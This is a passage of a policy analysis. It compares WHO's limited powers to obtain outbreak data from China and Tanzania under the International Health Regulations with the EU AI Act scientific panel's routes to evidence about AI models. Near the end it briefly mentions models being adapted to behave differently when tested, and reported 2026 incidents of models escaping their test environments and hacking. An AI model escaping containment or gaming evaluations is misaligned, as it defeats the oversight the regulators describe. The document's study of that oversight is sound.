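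On 23 January Chinese officials gave the committee much more information. According to WHO's (2020) subsequent statement, they reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. About 3% of confirmed cases had therefore died, although the statement gives the figure as 4%. A quarter of confirmed cases were severe. There were fourth-generation cases in Wuhan, meaning the virus had passed along a chain of several people, and second-generation cases elsewhere in China. The committee also saw a preliminary estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others on average. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1.

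The members remained equally divided and did not recommend a PHEIC. Several thought it was too early to declare one, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision, and the committee asked WHO to consider creating an intermediate alert level. It also asked China to keep sharing full data on all cases, including infections among health workers. Tedros accepted the committee's advice. He told reporters that the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one, according to Scoop's *Coronavirus* (2020).

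On 28 January Tedros met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, and they agreed that an international team of scientists should visit China. Tedros's staff had listed the information they wanted from China. During the trip, one official told an internal meeting that either "the floodgates open" or China would share nothing. On 29 January Tedros reconvened the committee, citing the continued rise in cases and human-to-human transmission outside China.

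The committee recommended a PHEIC on 30 January, and Tedros declared one. By then there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China, including eight cases of human-to-human transmission in Germany, Japan, the United States and Vietnam. A week earlier, the committee had seen evidence of such transmission only in China's data, but now it also had evidence from health authorities in those four countries. The committee's statement still welcomed the Chinese leadership's "commitment to transparency" (WHO, 2020).

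### What caused the delay?

One explanation is that China withheld data. A report by the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020), a political document written during a dispute over blame, describes efforts by the Chinese Communist Party to cover up the outbreak. Kang's evidence supports concealment in two instances. Officials held back the genome after state laboratories had decoded it, and from 14 to 20 January they prepared for an epidemic while telling the public that the risk was low. John Mackenzie, a member of the Emergency Committee, told the AP that detailed data began arriving very slowly once the central authorities became involved.

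Withheld data largely explains why WHO's advice was so cautious before 20 January. It explains less of the committee's decision on 23 January, by which time China had confirmed human-to-human transmission and reported chains of infection. Important gaps remained, as the committee's request for full case data shows. But all the members faced the same gaps, and about half thought the outbreak was a PHEIC despite them.

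Slow recognition inside China partly explains the delay in reporting before 14 January. Beijing could not pass on cases its own system had not recorded, and a Chinese health expert told the AP that China CDC "acted sluggishly, assuming all was fine". The case in Thailand seems to have alarmed national leaders more than anything they had heard from Wuhan. Slow recognition does not explain the delay in sharing the genome, which state laboratories had in full, or the six-day delay after Ma's teleconference.

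Concealment and slow recognition are also hard to separate, because each level of the government depended on reports from the level below. A Wuhan official who discouraged doctors from reporting cases was withholding information, but to leaders in Beijing the city appeared to have no new patients. Wuhan's mayor said he could disclose information only with authorisation from above. The Chinese state may therefore have kept its own leaders uninformed by punishing the people who could have warned them.

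China denies that it delayed. According to the white paper, it updated WHO regularly from 3 January and daily from 11 January, and it shared the genome on 12 January. Herlevi (2020), in *Fighting the Battle for the Pandemic Narrative*, interprets the white paper as an attempt to control the story of China's response, but many of the white paper's dates agree with WHO's. Frequent contact is also consistent with the complaints on the recordings, because daily updates can still omit patients' ages. The most serious weakness in China's account is that its dated entries for January omit key facts, including the order forbidding laboratories to publish, Zhang's release of the genome on 11 January and the 12 days without new cases.

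Ray Yip, a former head of the US disease control agency's office in China, told the AP that Chinese officials "may not have said the right thing, but they were doing the right thing", and that waiting until 20 January to sound the alarm was not unreasonable. Private preparation did help Chinese hospitals, but not WHO or other countries, which could not prepare for a danger they had not heard about.

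The committee's reading of its criteria best explains the delay from 23 to 30 January. Several members thought that an all-or-nothing alarm required more evidence than they had. The Independent Panel largely blamed the rules. It called the IHR "a conservative instrument" that constrains rapid action, and found that WHO had followed its established practice of advising on the balance of existing evidence. According to PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*, the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, had ordered the review, and Tedros had named its two chairs. That is some reason to be cautious about the panel's mild treatment of individuals, though its findings were still uncomfortable for WHO.

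WHO's wish to keep China's cooperation explains its public tone and its decision not to rebuke China as it had Tanzania. It may also have made Tedros less willing to declare a PHEIC on 23 January, when the committee was divided and the final decision was his. There is no direct evidence of this, and nothing in the AP's account of the recordings shows WHO's leaders pressing committee members to vote against a declaration. It is also unclear whether the approach worked. WHO got its two-day visit to Wuhan and Xi's agreement to a larger mission, but that mission did not begin work until 16 February. Experts who spoke to the AP thought confronting China might have ended WHO's access altogether. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a global health professor, shared that concern but said Tedros's continued defence of China had damaged WHO's credibility.

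### Did the evidence justify an alarm on 22 January?

The Independent Panel judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by the committee's first meeting on 22 January. The treaty's definition supports this, because it requires an international risk and a possible need for coordination. By 22 January a previously unknown virus had infected health workers, was spreading between people in Wuhan and had reached Thailand, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The committee also called for exit screening at Chinese airports, active surveillance in all countries and an international mission, which implied a need for coordination.

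Members who wanted to wait had reasonable arguments. The known cases abroad were few and had come from China, nobody knew how far the virus had spread, and Wuhan was about to shut its transport links. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, told the AP that premature warnings can damage health officials' credibility. But these arguments concern whether an alarm would be wise, while the definition requires only a risk of international spread, which sick travellers in four countries had already shown. The Panel wrote with hindsight, but about half of the committee reached the same conclusion at the time.

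A PHEIC would have been harder to justify in the first half of January, when WHO's count of confirmed cases stayed at 41. The Panel thought WHO could have given a more limited warning then by telling countries to assume that the virus spread between people until the evidence showed otherwise. WHO would not have needed more data from China to do this, because many respiratory viruses spread between people. The assumption could have been wrong, since the coronavirus that causes MERS does not spread easily between people. In that case, countries would have taken some unnecessary precautions.

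Waiting until 30 January did harm if countries would have acted on an earlier alarm. According to retrospective China CDC data reported by the AP, the outbreak grew 100-fold to 200-fold from 2 to 30 January, doubling about every four days. At that average rate, infections would have roughly quadrupled between 22 and 30 January. But most governments did little even after the PHEIC declaration. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and found that many countries took concerted action only in March, when they already had widespread cases or saw hospitals filling up elsewhere. An alarm on 22 January would have given governments eight more days, but many might not have used them.

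## What can WHO do when a state does not share its data?

Under the IHR, WHO can question a state, use reports from other sources, warn other governments and declare an emergency over the state's objections. It cannot send inspectors into a country without permission, and it cannot penalize a state that withholds information.

### From notification to declaration

The state where an event occurs assesses it first. Article 6 of the International Health Regulations requires the state to use the four questions in Annex 2: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO. Article 7 requires it to supply all relevant public health information about an unusual event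 that may be a public health emergency of international concern. A state that knows too little to answer the questions should still keep WHO advised under Article 8.

If a state does not share its data, Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from other sources, such as newspapers or doctors. WHO must first try to verify these reports with the state but does not have to succeed, so a state that ignores the request can delay WHO but cannot stop it from using them.

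The treaty defines verification as information that the state itself provides about an event, so WHO has to check a rumour by asking a government that may have reason to deny it. Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to reply, and a short denial can meet that deadline.

If the state declines WHO's offer to help assess the event and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states, taking the first state's views into account.

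WHO's freedom to share information depends on the source. Under Article 11, WHO normally keeps a state's notification from other governments until it has declared a PHEIC or confirmed international spread, or until certain other conditions show that other countries need to act. This restriction does not cover unofficial reports. Confidentiality gives governments some reason to notify early, but it also means WHO can sometimes tell other countries more about a rumour than about a case a government has reported.

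Legally, the Director-General could in principle declare a PHEIC without official data, on outside evidence alone. Article 12 requires a Director-General who thinks a PHEIC is occurring to consult the affected state. If they do not agree within 48 hours, the Director-General can go ahead with the Emergency Committee's advice. Article 49 lets the state present its views to the committee, but the state may not ask for a postponement to do so. The Director-General then weighs the state's information alongside the Annex 2 questions, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence and an assessment of the risk.

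WHO cannot enter a hospital or laboratory against the state's wishes at any point in this procedure. The treaty defines inspection as an examination by a country's own health authorities or under their supervision. A state that breaks the treaty's rules faces no fine and keeps all its rights under the treaty. If WHO and a state disagree about what the treaty requires, Article 56 refers the dispute to the World Health Assembly, which is made up of WHO's member states.

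### What SARS changed

WHO had weaker powers when SARS emerged. The 1969 regulations then in force required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not oblige China to report a new kind of pneumonia. They also did not provide for WHO to act on unofficial reports. In May 2003, while SARS was still spreading, the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to take such reports into account. The 2005 revision turned this request into Article 9 and replaced the short list of diseases with a duty to report any event that may be a PHEIC.

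The new rule, Article 9, helped in January 2020 because it let WHO demand an answer from China about an outbreak WHO had read about online. But it is mainly a remedy for hidden outbreaks, and it helps much less when an outbreak is public knowledge and only the government has the details.

### Tanzania, September 2019

WHO used almost all of these powers in a dispute with Tanzania. Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and on 8 September 2019 a doctor who had recently returned from Uganda died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, reportedly with Ebola-like symptoms. WHO heard of the death unofficially on 10 September and immediately asked Tanzania to verify it. This sequence of events comes from a public WHO notice, which the blog Avian Flu Diary reproduced in *WHO DON : Cases of Undiagnosed Febrile Illness* (2019).

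On 11 September WHO received an unofficial report that the doctor had tested positive for Ebola at the national laboratory. It also heard of two more suspected patients, one of whom later tested negative. Tanzania had sent no details, so WHO assessed the risk without them and rated it very high for Tanzania, high for the region and low for the world. It informed other governments through a password-protected website and sent a team of experts to its office in Tanzania. The team could assist the national investigation only if Tanzania asked.

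Tanzania reported on 14 September that it had no confirmed cases and that two suspected patients had tested negative. It did not indicate what else might have caused the illnesses, according to WHO AFRO's *Tanzanian authorities inform WHO they have no cases of Ebola* (2019). Two days later, Tanzania told WHO that it was not considering a second test at a WHO partner laboratory abroad. On 19 September WHO asked about a reportedly sick contact of the doctor, and Tanzania replied the same day that it had no Ebola cases and no suspected cases in hospital. The reply met the 24-hour deadline, but WHO still had no clinical data, investigation results or tests for other diseases.

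WHO published its notice on 21 September, listing its requests and the information it had not received. Al Jazeera's *Tanzania not sharing information on suspected Ebola cases* called the notice a "rare public rebuke". WHO also advised other countries against restricting travel or trade, which may have limited the damage to Tanzania's economy.

Tanzania did not quickly share the data after the rebuke. On 24 September WHO said it still lacked the information it needed to assess the risks, according to UN News' *Tanzania urged to provide more information on suspected Ebola case*. International SOS, a company that advises travellers on health and security, had nothing new to report on 2 October in *WHO investigating cases of an unknown illness* (2019). But other governments learned how little WHO knew, and they could apply their own pressure. The US health secretary, Alex Azar, had already called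 on Tanzania to share its laboratory findings, and he asked the head of the US disease control agency to go there, according to press reports collected by KFF, a health policy organisation.

Tanzania's refusal to allow a second test was more suspicious than ordinary silence, because a second laboratory could have confirmed a negative result. But the refusal did not prove that the doctor had Ebola. Tanzania had never reported a case, and according to one of the reports KFF collected, Ebola there could lead tourists to cancel their trips. A government might refuse a second test because it feared a false positive, or because sending a sample abroad would make news. WHO knew of no signs of widespread transmission, which made a large hidden outbreak unlikely but did not rule out a single case.

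This outcome weakens the argument that publicly rebuking China in January 2020 would have got WHO the details it wanted. A rebuke might still have warned other governments not to trust the low case count.

### Missing data on the origin of COVID-19

Giving a panel more time does not necessarily get it the data it needs. In November 2021 WHO appointed 27 experts to its Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), which spent three and a half years studying how the COVID-19 pandemic began. WHO asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories, but China did not provide them. When SAGO published its report on 27 June 2025, WHO (2025) announced that much of the information needed to evaluate every hypothesis fully "has not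 been provided".

The group worked instead from published papers, intelligence statements, scientific presentations and its own discussions, according to EMPHNET's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS‑CoV‑2*. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but they could not establish when, where or how the virus entered the human population. The group also could not rule out a laboratory accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

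Not all the members accepted the result. According to Global News, Tedros said one had resigned and three others had asked for their names to be removed from the report. He also expressed concern that China had not provided more information.

China has consistently denied the possibility of a laboratory leak and suggested that the search should extend to other countries, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *WHO experts issue final report on COVID-19's origin*. Evidence from elsewhere would matter if the virus had circulated there first, but it could not replace records of what happened in Wuhan. Some of the missing material might support China's position. If there was no accident, laboratory records could help show that, and details of the market animals could strengthen the case for an animal origin.

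Article 6 lists the source of a risk among the details a state should supply "where possible" after notifying WHO of an event. Neither SAGO nor WHO could enforce this. The experts could only publish their conclusions and say which data they lacked.

### The 2024 amendments

After the pandemic, states proposed more than 300 amendments to the IHR. The World Health Assembly adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024, which entered into force on 19 September 2025. The marked-up text that WHO sent to governments shows that the amendments changed little about WHO's access to information.

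| Situation | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| State has too little information to assess an event (Article 8) | It may keep WHO advised | It should keep WHO advised |
| WHO asks a state to verify a report (Article 10) | State must reply within 24 hours | No change |
| State declines WHO's help and the risk is large (Article 10) | WHO may share what it knows with other states | WHO should share it |
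| WHO wants to visit the site (Articles 10 and 13) | State must agree | No change |
| Director-General sees an emergency (Article 12) | PHEIC | PHEIC, with "pandemic emergency" as a higher level |
| State withholds information | No penalty | No penalty |

In treaties, "should" is weaker than "shall", so the new wording in Articles 8 and 10 encourages disclosure but does not strictly require it. The change to Article 10 may still matter, because a WHO official who wants to warn other governments about an uncooperative state can now cite an expectation in the treaty, which previously only permitted such warnings.

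A pandemic emergency is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) caused by a communicable disease that meets further conditions, such as wide spread across several countries and a high risk of overwhelming their health systems. States added this level above a PHEIC but rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below it, similar to the intermediate level that the Emergency Committee had suggested in January 2020. A committee with incomplete evidence therefore still has to choose between a PHEIC and no alert when an early warning would be most useful.

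Some amendments to the IHR may improve reporting indirectly. Each state must designate a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, which could help where one office does not pass information to another. A new financial mechanism coordinates existing funds and is meant to help poorer countries find money for surveillance and laboratories. WHO must also work to remove barriers to vaccines and other health products during a PHEIC. These measures address lack of capacity and the disadvantages of reporting, but they do little about a government that has the data and does not want to share it.

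The amendments also created a committee of all the treaty's parties to support its implementation. The committee is "facilitative and consultative in nature only". It can discuss why states fail to report, but it cannot punish them. The European Union and the United States had wanted a body with more power to check compliance.

### Which states rejected the amendments?

Amendments to the IHR bind every party that does not object in time. Palestine joined the treaty in December 2025, bringing the number of parties to 197. *Update from the World Health Organization*, a later presentation by Shideed and Barragán Montes, listed the 2024 amendments as in force for 184 of them. Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States had rejected the amendments. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia were on a slower timetable because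 they had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the deadlines. The 2024 amendments were due to take effect for these three on 19 September 2026 unless they objected by March of that year.

Seven of the eleven states that initially rejected the amendments, including Canada and Germany, did so because their parliaments had to approve new international obligations first. Germany was no longer on the list in the WHO presentation. China and Tanzania were not on it either, so the amended rules apply to both.

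The United States objected to the changes to the IHR on political grounds, although its own proposals in January 2022 had started the process. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in July 2025 that the rejection protected US sovereignty, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*. The older version of the IHR still binds the United States, which must notify WHO and answer requests for verification.

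### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. The South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, explains that states have to ratify the agreement before it can enter into force. The agreement has no procedure of its own for declaring an emergency and relies on the Director-General's declarations under the IHR.

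The agreement could improve access to pathogen samples and genetic sequences, which states would supply under a planned sharing system. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to allocate 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests to WHO during a pandemic, so that poorer countries could get them. The Assembly left the details to a working group, whose work the WHO presentation still listed as the next step.

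The arrangement resembles the vaccine programme that preceded a rise in meningitis reporting in Africa. It might persuade a government to share if that government fears being left without vaccines. Indonesia, for example, stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines it could not afford. The promise of vaccines would probably matter less to a government worried about tourism or embarrassment. Virus samples also don't provide the patient records or information about who infected whom that WHO badly needed in January 2020.

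### Should WHO have a right to inspect?

In 2021, the Independent Panel recommended that WHO's experts have short-notice access to outbreak sites, receive samples, and hold standing visas. It also wanted WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's prior approval. The 2024 amendments do not include this right of access.

The main objection to giving WHO inspection powers is sovereignty. Hospitals and laboratories hold patients' records, commercial secrets and sometimes military research, and a government may not want foreign officials to decide when to examine them. Article 3 of the International Health Regulations recognises the sovereign right of states to make their own health laws. Inspection powers could also drive countries out of the treaty, which aims at universal participation, and WHO would then lose their notifications as well. Several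 states would not accept even the modest amendments of 2024.

Supporters of inspections can reply that an outbreak is not purely domestic when travellers can carry it abroad, and that Article 3 also asks states to uphold the purpose of the IHR when making health laws. States can accept inspections by treaty without giving up control of policy, as many have done for nuclear material. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* makes a related point about the 2024 amendments, which leave WHO's recommendations non-binding. Inspectors could similarly establish how many people were ill and leave the government to decide how to respond.

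The reply answers the objection in principle better than the practical one. A right to enter would not guarantee good evidence. Beijing's own experts missed human-to-human transmission in Wuhan in early January 2020, partly because their search criteria were too narrow. Foreign inspectors might have used broader criteria, but they would still have depended on local doctors who had reason to fear speaking.

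A narrower power would be easier for states to accept. They could agree in advance to send a sample to a foreign laboratory whenever WHO had a credible report of a dangerous disease. In Tanzania, a usable sample from the doctor could have settled whether he had Ebola without a hospital inspection. This rule would help less when the missing evidence is a list of patients or a laboratory's records.

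Today a government can decline WHO's help without breaking any rule, and it may have innocent reasons to do so. If it had promised in advance to send the sample, refusing would openly break that promise, and the Emergency Committee would have better grounds for treating the refusal as a warning sign. Without a penalty, though, the government could still refuse.

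## How can the EU's AI panel obtain evidence about a model?

The European Commission can demand access to an AI model and fine a provider that refuses, powers that WHO lacks over states. The Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office. The scientific panel does not have them, so it works from public material, hearings and documents that the Commission requests for it. The Commission can also appoint individual panel members to examine a model on its behalf.

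The European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel supplements the AI Act with detailed rules on hearings, requests and alerts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) does the same for evaluations of models.

| Route | Who has to agree | What it can provide | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public material | Nobody | Published reports, research and news | Everyone |
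| Hearing | Three members, the Chair and the Secretariat | Whatever the participants choose to say | The panel, with conclusions made public |
| Request for information | 20 of 60 members, the AI Office and the Commission | A provider's documents and written answers | The rapporteur and two contributors |
| Appointment as an evaluator | The Commission | Access to the model | The appointed member, working for the Commission |

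### Public material and hearings

Members can use public material at any time. No rule requires a qualified alert to contain confidential evidence, so the panel could base one entirely on system cards, research papers and news reports. Members who test a publicly available model in their own research could presumably use those results too.

A hearing needs the cooperation of the panel's Secretariat as well as the support of three members and the Chair. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the Secretariat. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) states that the panel holds hearings "in agreement with the Secretariat", so Commission staff could prevent one. The panel can invite outside researchers or companies that build products on a model, but it cannot require anyone to attend,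 including the model's provider. The panel's rules set no fine for a misleading answer.

### Members as evaluators

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

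Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission may ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logs that could record what the evaluators do. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed this last power in the draft because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. Uuk wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

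The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call for experts. It must take into account any contracts the members had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an evaluator, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the evaluator does not meet the criteria.

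A panel member who becomes an evaluator works for the Commission, and neither regulation gives that member a right to share the results with the rest of the panel. If the Commission finds that the two roles conflict, it must reassign the member's current panel task. So the member who knows a model best may be unable to help the panel assess it.

### A request for information, step by step

Suppose a developer reports in its system card that experts tested whether its model helps people grow a dangerous virus, but gives only a one-line conclusion. Some panel members want to see the full results.

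Only a rapporteur, a member who leads a particular task, can submit a request, and at least a third of the panel's members (20 of the current 60) must authorise it. The Commission appoints the rapporteur after consulting the Chair, and may add two contributors.

The request must name the rapporteur and the contributors and state its purpose. It must show that the information is necessary, meaning that the rapporteur could not carry out the task without it. It must also show that the request is proportionate, meaning that the amount, scope, level of detail and type of information do not exceed what the task needs. A request for the method and results of the virus test would probably meet this standard, but one for every safety test the developer has ever run probably would not.

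The AI Office has two weeks to process the request, but the period starts only when the request is complete. If the rapporteur submits it on 1 March, the office should decide by 15 March. If the office asks for more information on 12 March and the rapporteur replies on 20 March, the deadline moves to 3 April. The regulation does not limit how often the office can ask.

The AI Office can refuse a panel request that it considers unnecessary or disproportionate, and it must take trade secrets into account. It must give the panel its reasons and report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives, so member states could notice a pattern of refusals. The panel has no right of appeal under the regulation. Even after a favourable assessment, the Commission "may" request the evidence but does not have to, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

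If the Commission sends the request, it can extend the provider's deadline for good reasons. Neither Article 91 nor the two regulations set a maximum. In the example, if the Commission wrote to the developer on 3 April and allowed four weeks, the answer would arrive on 1 May, two months after the rapporteur first asked.

Before reading the answer, the rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and must explain how he or she will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. Otherwise, the rapporteur and contributors can read the documents through a secure system for a limited time. They can ask for an extension but have to justify it.

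The panel may not be able to use a formal request to learn about a model that a company is still testing. Some legal experts believe the Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market.

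### A qualified alert, step by step

Suppose the rapporteur finds the virus results alarming. Article 90 does not define the "reason to suspect" that an alert requires, but suspicion is a lower standard than proof. The suspected risk must still be concrete and identifiable. A claim that this model gives untrained people usable instructions for growing the virus would fit that description much better than a general worry about powerful models.

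The panel can also issue an alert about a model's classification. The Act presumes that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel could base such an alert on an outside estimate of the computing power used, without evidence of harm.

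An alert must give the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel can add any other information it considers relevant. In the virus case, the rapporteur would probably want to attach the test results. The AI Office must provide a secure channel for sending such evidence.

At least 31 of the 60 members must support the alert. The regulation requires a majority of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If only 45 members vote, the alert fails even with 30 votes for and 15 against. The panel's rules of procedure can also include a silence procedure, in which a proposal typically passes unless someone objects before a deadline.

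The lower threshold for requests is useful because 20 members can ask for evidence even if the other 40 see no danger, and the answer might then persuade the 11 more members needed for an alert.

The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert and can ask for more information first, as it can with a request. It can then request documents, evaluate the model, request corrective measures from the provider, or close the alert. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, and the Secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

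The AI Office does not have to explain why it closed an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses a request for information. The regulation's list of what the Secretariat must publish includes opinions and recommendations but not qualified alerts, so the public might never learn that the panel issued an alert and the AI Office closed it. Nothing in the regulation stops the panel from sending another alert with better evidence.

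An evaluation can follow an alert, so the best evidence about a model may arrive only after the panel has voted. This order works if members treat an alert as grounds for an investigation. If they require near-certainty before voting for an alert, they may be waiting for results that only an evaluation could produce.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts to monitor models in the year before August 2026, when it would gain its full enforcement powers. But the Commission did not announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those twelve months.

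### Asking for documents nobody on the panel has seen

The panel has to justify a request before it has seen the documents. A rapporteur who does not know which tests a developer ran will struggle to show that a request for the results is no broader than necessary. The requirement that the task be impossible without the information is also strict. Read literally, it would exclude documents that would greatly improve an assessment but are not essential to it.

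The rapporteur can ask for standard documents by name, but internal logs and notes about an incident are much harder to request because the provider may be the only one who knows they exist. A rapporteur could first ask for a list of the provider's safety tests and then request the important results. This would require getting 20 authorisations and waiting for the AI Office twice.

### Voting on evidence that few members have read

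If the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors, only those three members can read the confidential documents. An alert requires 31 votes, so at least 28 of the members voting for it would not have seen them. The AI Office, which decides what to do about the alert, would have access to the documents.

All 60 members have signed declarations of confidentiality, but the regulation does not specify whether the rapporteur may summarise the documents for the others. It forbids members to disclose confidential information, and a cautious rapporteur might think this covers sharing it with colleagues. The rapporteur could leave out the confidential details, but the summary might then be too vague to persuade anyone.

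A large majority may therefore be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose each of the three readers independently has an 80% chance of judging the evidence correctly. The majority view among them will be right about 90% of the time. If the other 57 members simply follow that view, a vote of 60 to 0 is no more reliable. The others can improve on this by questioning the readers' argument or comparing it with public evidence, but they cannot tell whether the readers misunderstood a test result.

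### Alerts without a rapporteur

Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative at any time, but only an appointed rapporteur can ask for documents. A group preparing an alert may therefore have nobody who can request the evidence it needs.

The panel can request information to support an alert, because Article 68 lists alerts among its tasks and it can make requests for those tasks. The Commission's 2025 call for experts says the Secretariat may also appoint a rapporteur for a qualified alert, but it does not have to, and no rule requires it to explain a refusal. Members can vote for an alert without the Commission's approval, but they may need its cooperation to get confidential evidence for it.

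The panel regulation is also inconsistent about who appoints the rapporteur. One article assigns the appointment to the Commission, while another refers to a rapporteur appointed by the Secretariat. Lack of pay may be a further obstacle. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are unpaid.

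The panel's rules of procedure could resolve some of these problems, for example by setting a deadline for appointing a rapporteur once members begin an alert, or by specifying how a rapporteur should brief the other members before a vote. The rules could not give more members access to the documents, because the regulation restricts that access. The Secretariat proposes the rules and must agree to them, so the panel cannot write them alone.

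The panel's rules of procedure are supposed to be public. The European Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists the members and links to their declarations but does not mention the rules. Outsiders cannot tell from it whether the panel has dealt with these problems or even adopted its rules.

### Reports that go to the AI Office

The AI Office receives many of the documents a rapporteur would want. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice adds more detailed commitments. Providers can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

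The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Providers that sign up must send the AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that the report describes the model and how the provider assessed and reduced its systemic risks. The panel could learn much more from this report than from a short system card.

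Signatories must also track and document information about serious incidents, report it "without undue delay" and take corrective action, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a reporting deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. BCLP, a law firm, says these deadlines come from the Act, while ALLAI says they come from the code. If ALLAI is right, the deadlines do not bind providers that have not signed the code.

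The code's *Transparency Chapter*, introduced by its working group's chair, Nuria Oliver, and vice-chair, Rishi Bommasani, also includes a standard form for documenting a model. Each item on the form is marked for companies that build on the model, the AI Office or national authorities, but none is marked for the panel.

Articles 68 and 90 to 92 and the panel regulation give the panel no automatic right to see any of these reports. The request procedure is also a poor fit, because it covers documents that the Commission asks a provider for on the panel's behalf, and the AI Office already has the reports. The office might be able to share them, since panel members also have a duty of confidentiality, but the panel cannot require it to.

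In July 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informally briefed the Commission about hacking incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The panel's rules did not require the Commission to pass this information on to the panel's experts.

### The case for confidentiality

There are good reasons to restrict access. A provider's documents may reveal how it trained or secured its model, and a competitor could use them to copy expensive work. *Article 78* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Some documents would also be dangerous if leaked. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped people grow a virus might help someone else do the same.

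Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Suppose every reader independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking a document, whether by accident or on purpose. The chance of a leak is then about 1.5% with three readers and about 26% with 60. Most of the panel's members work at universities, and they may not all be able to store secret documents as safely as the AI Office can.

Confidentiality can also help a regulator learn more, because a company that trusts the AI Office with its secrets has less reason to challenge a request in court or keep its reports vague. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), confidential disclosure to authorities protects trade secrets while still allowing meaningful oversight. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) describe the Act as a whole as following this approach, with more sensitive information going to narrower audiences.

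Some of this protection also covers the panel. If the Commission brings a case that could lead to a fine, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file, but it has no right to see the panel's internal documents and correspondence. Members can therefore write frankly about a company with less fear that its lawyers will read their drafts.

These arguments support strict security, but they do not show that three is the right number of readers. European competition law uses "confidentiality rings", in which a named group may read secret documents under strict conditions. The 2026 regulation has a similar arrangement for providers that face a fine, which normally lets a limited number of their outside lawyers and technical experts read the Commission's documents without redactions. The Commission could create a ring for the panel too, but it would first have to amend the panel regulation.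 With the same 0.5% risk per reader, going from three readers to ten would raise the chance of a leak from 1.5% to about 5%, but it would let seven more experts check the evidence before a vote.

The Commission could also publish a summary of each evaluation, with legitimate trade secrets removed. Uuk asked for this, complaining that the draft rules on evaluations protected providers' interests and did nothing to inform the public. The final regulation does not require it. A summary would come too late for an alert that led to the evaluation, but it would give all 60 panel members the same evidence when they next had to judge that model or a similar one.

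## What has the EU panel been able to find out since June 2026?

By late November 2026, the scientific panel had helped the AI Office question OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. The Commission had announced the questions but no answers. Most of what outsiders know about that year's incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them, one of the victims, and the press.

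### From appointment to the first questions

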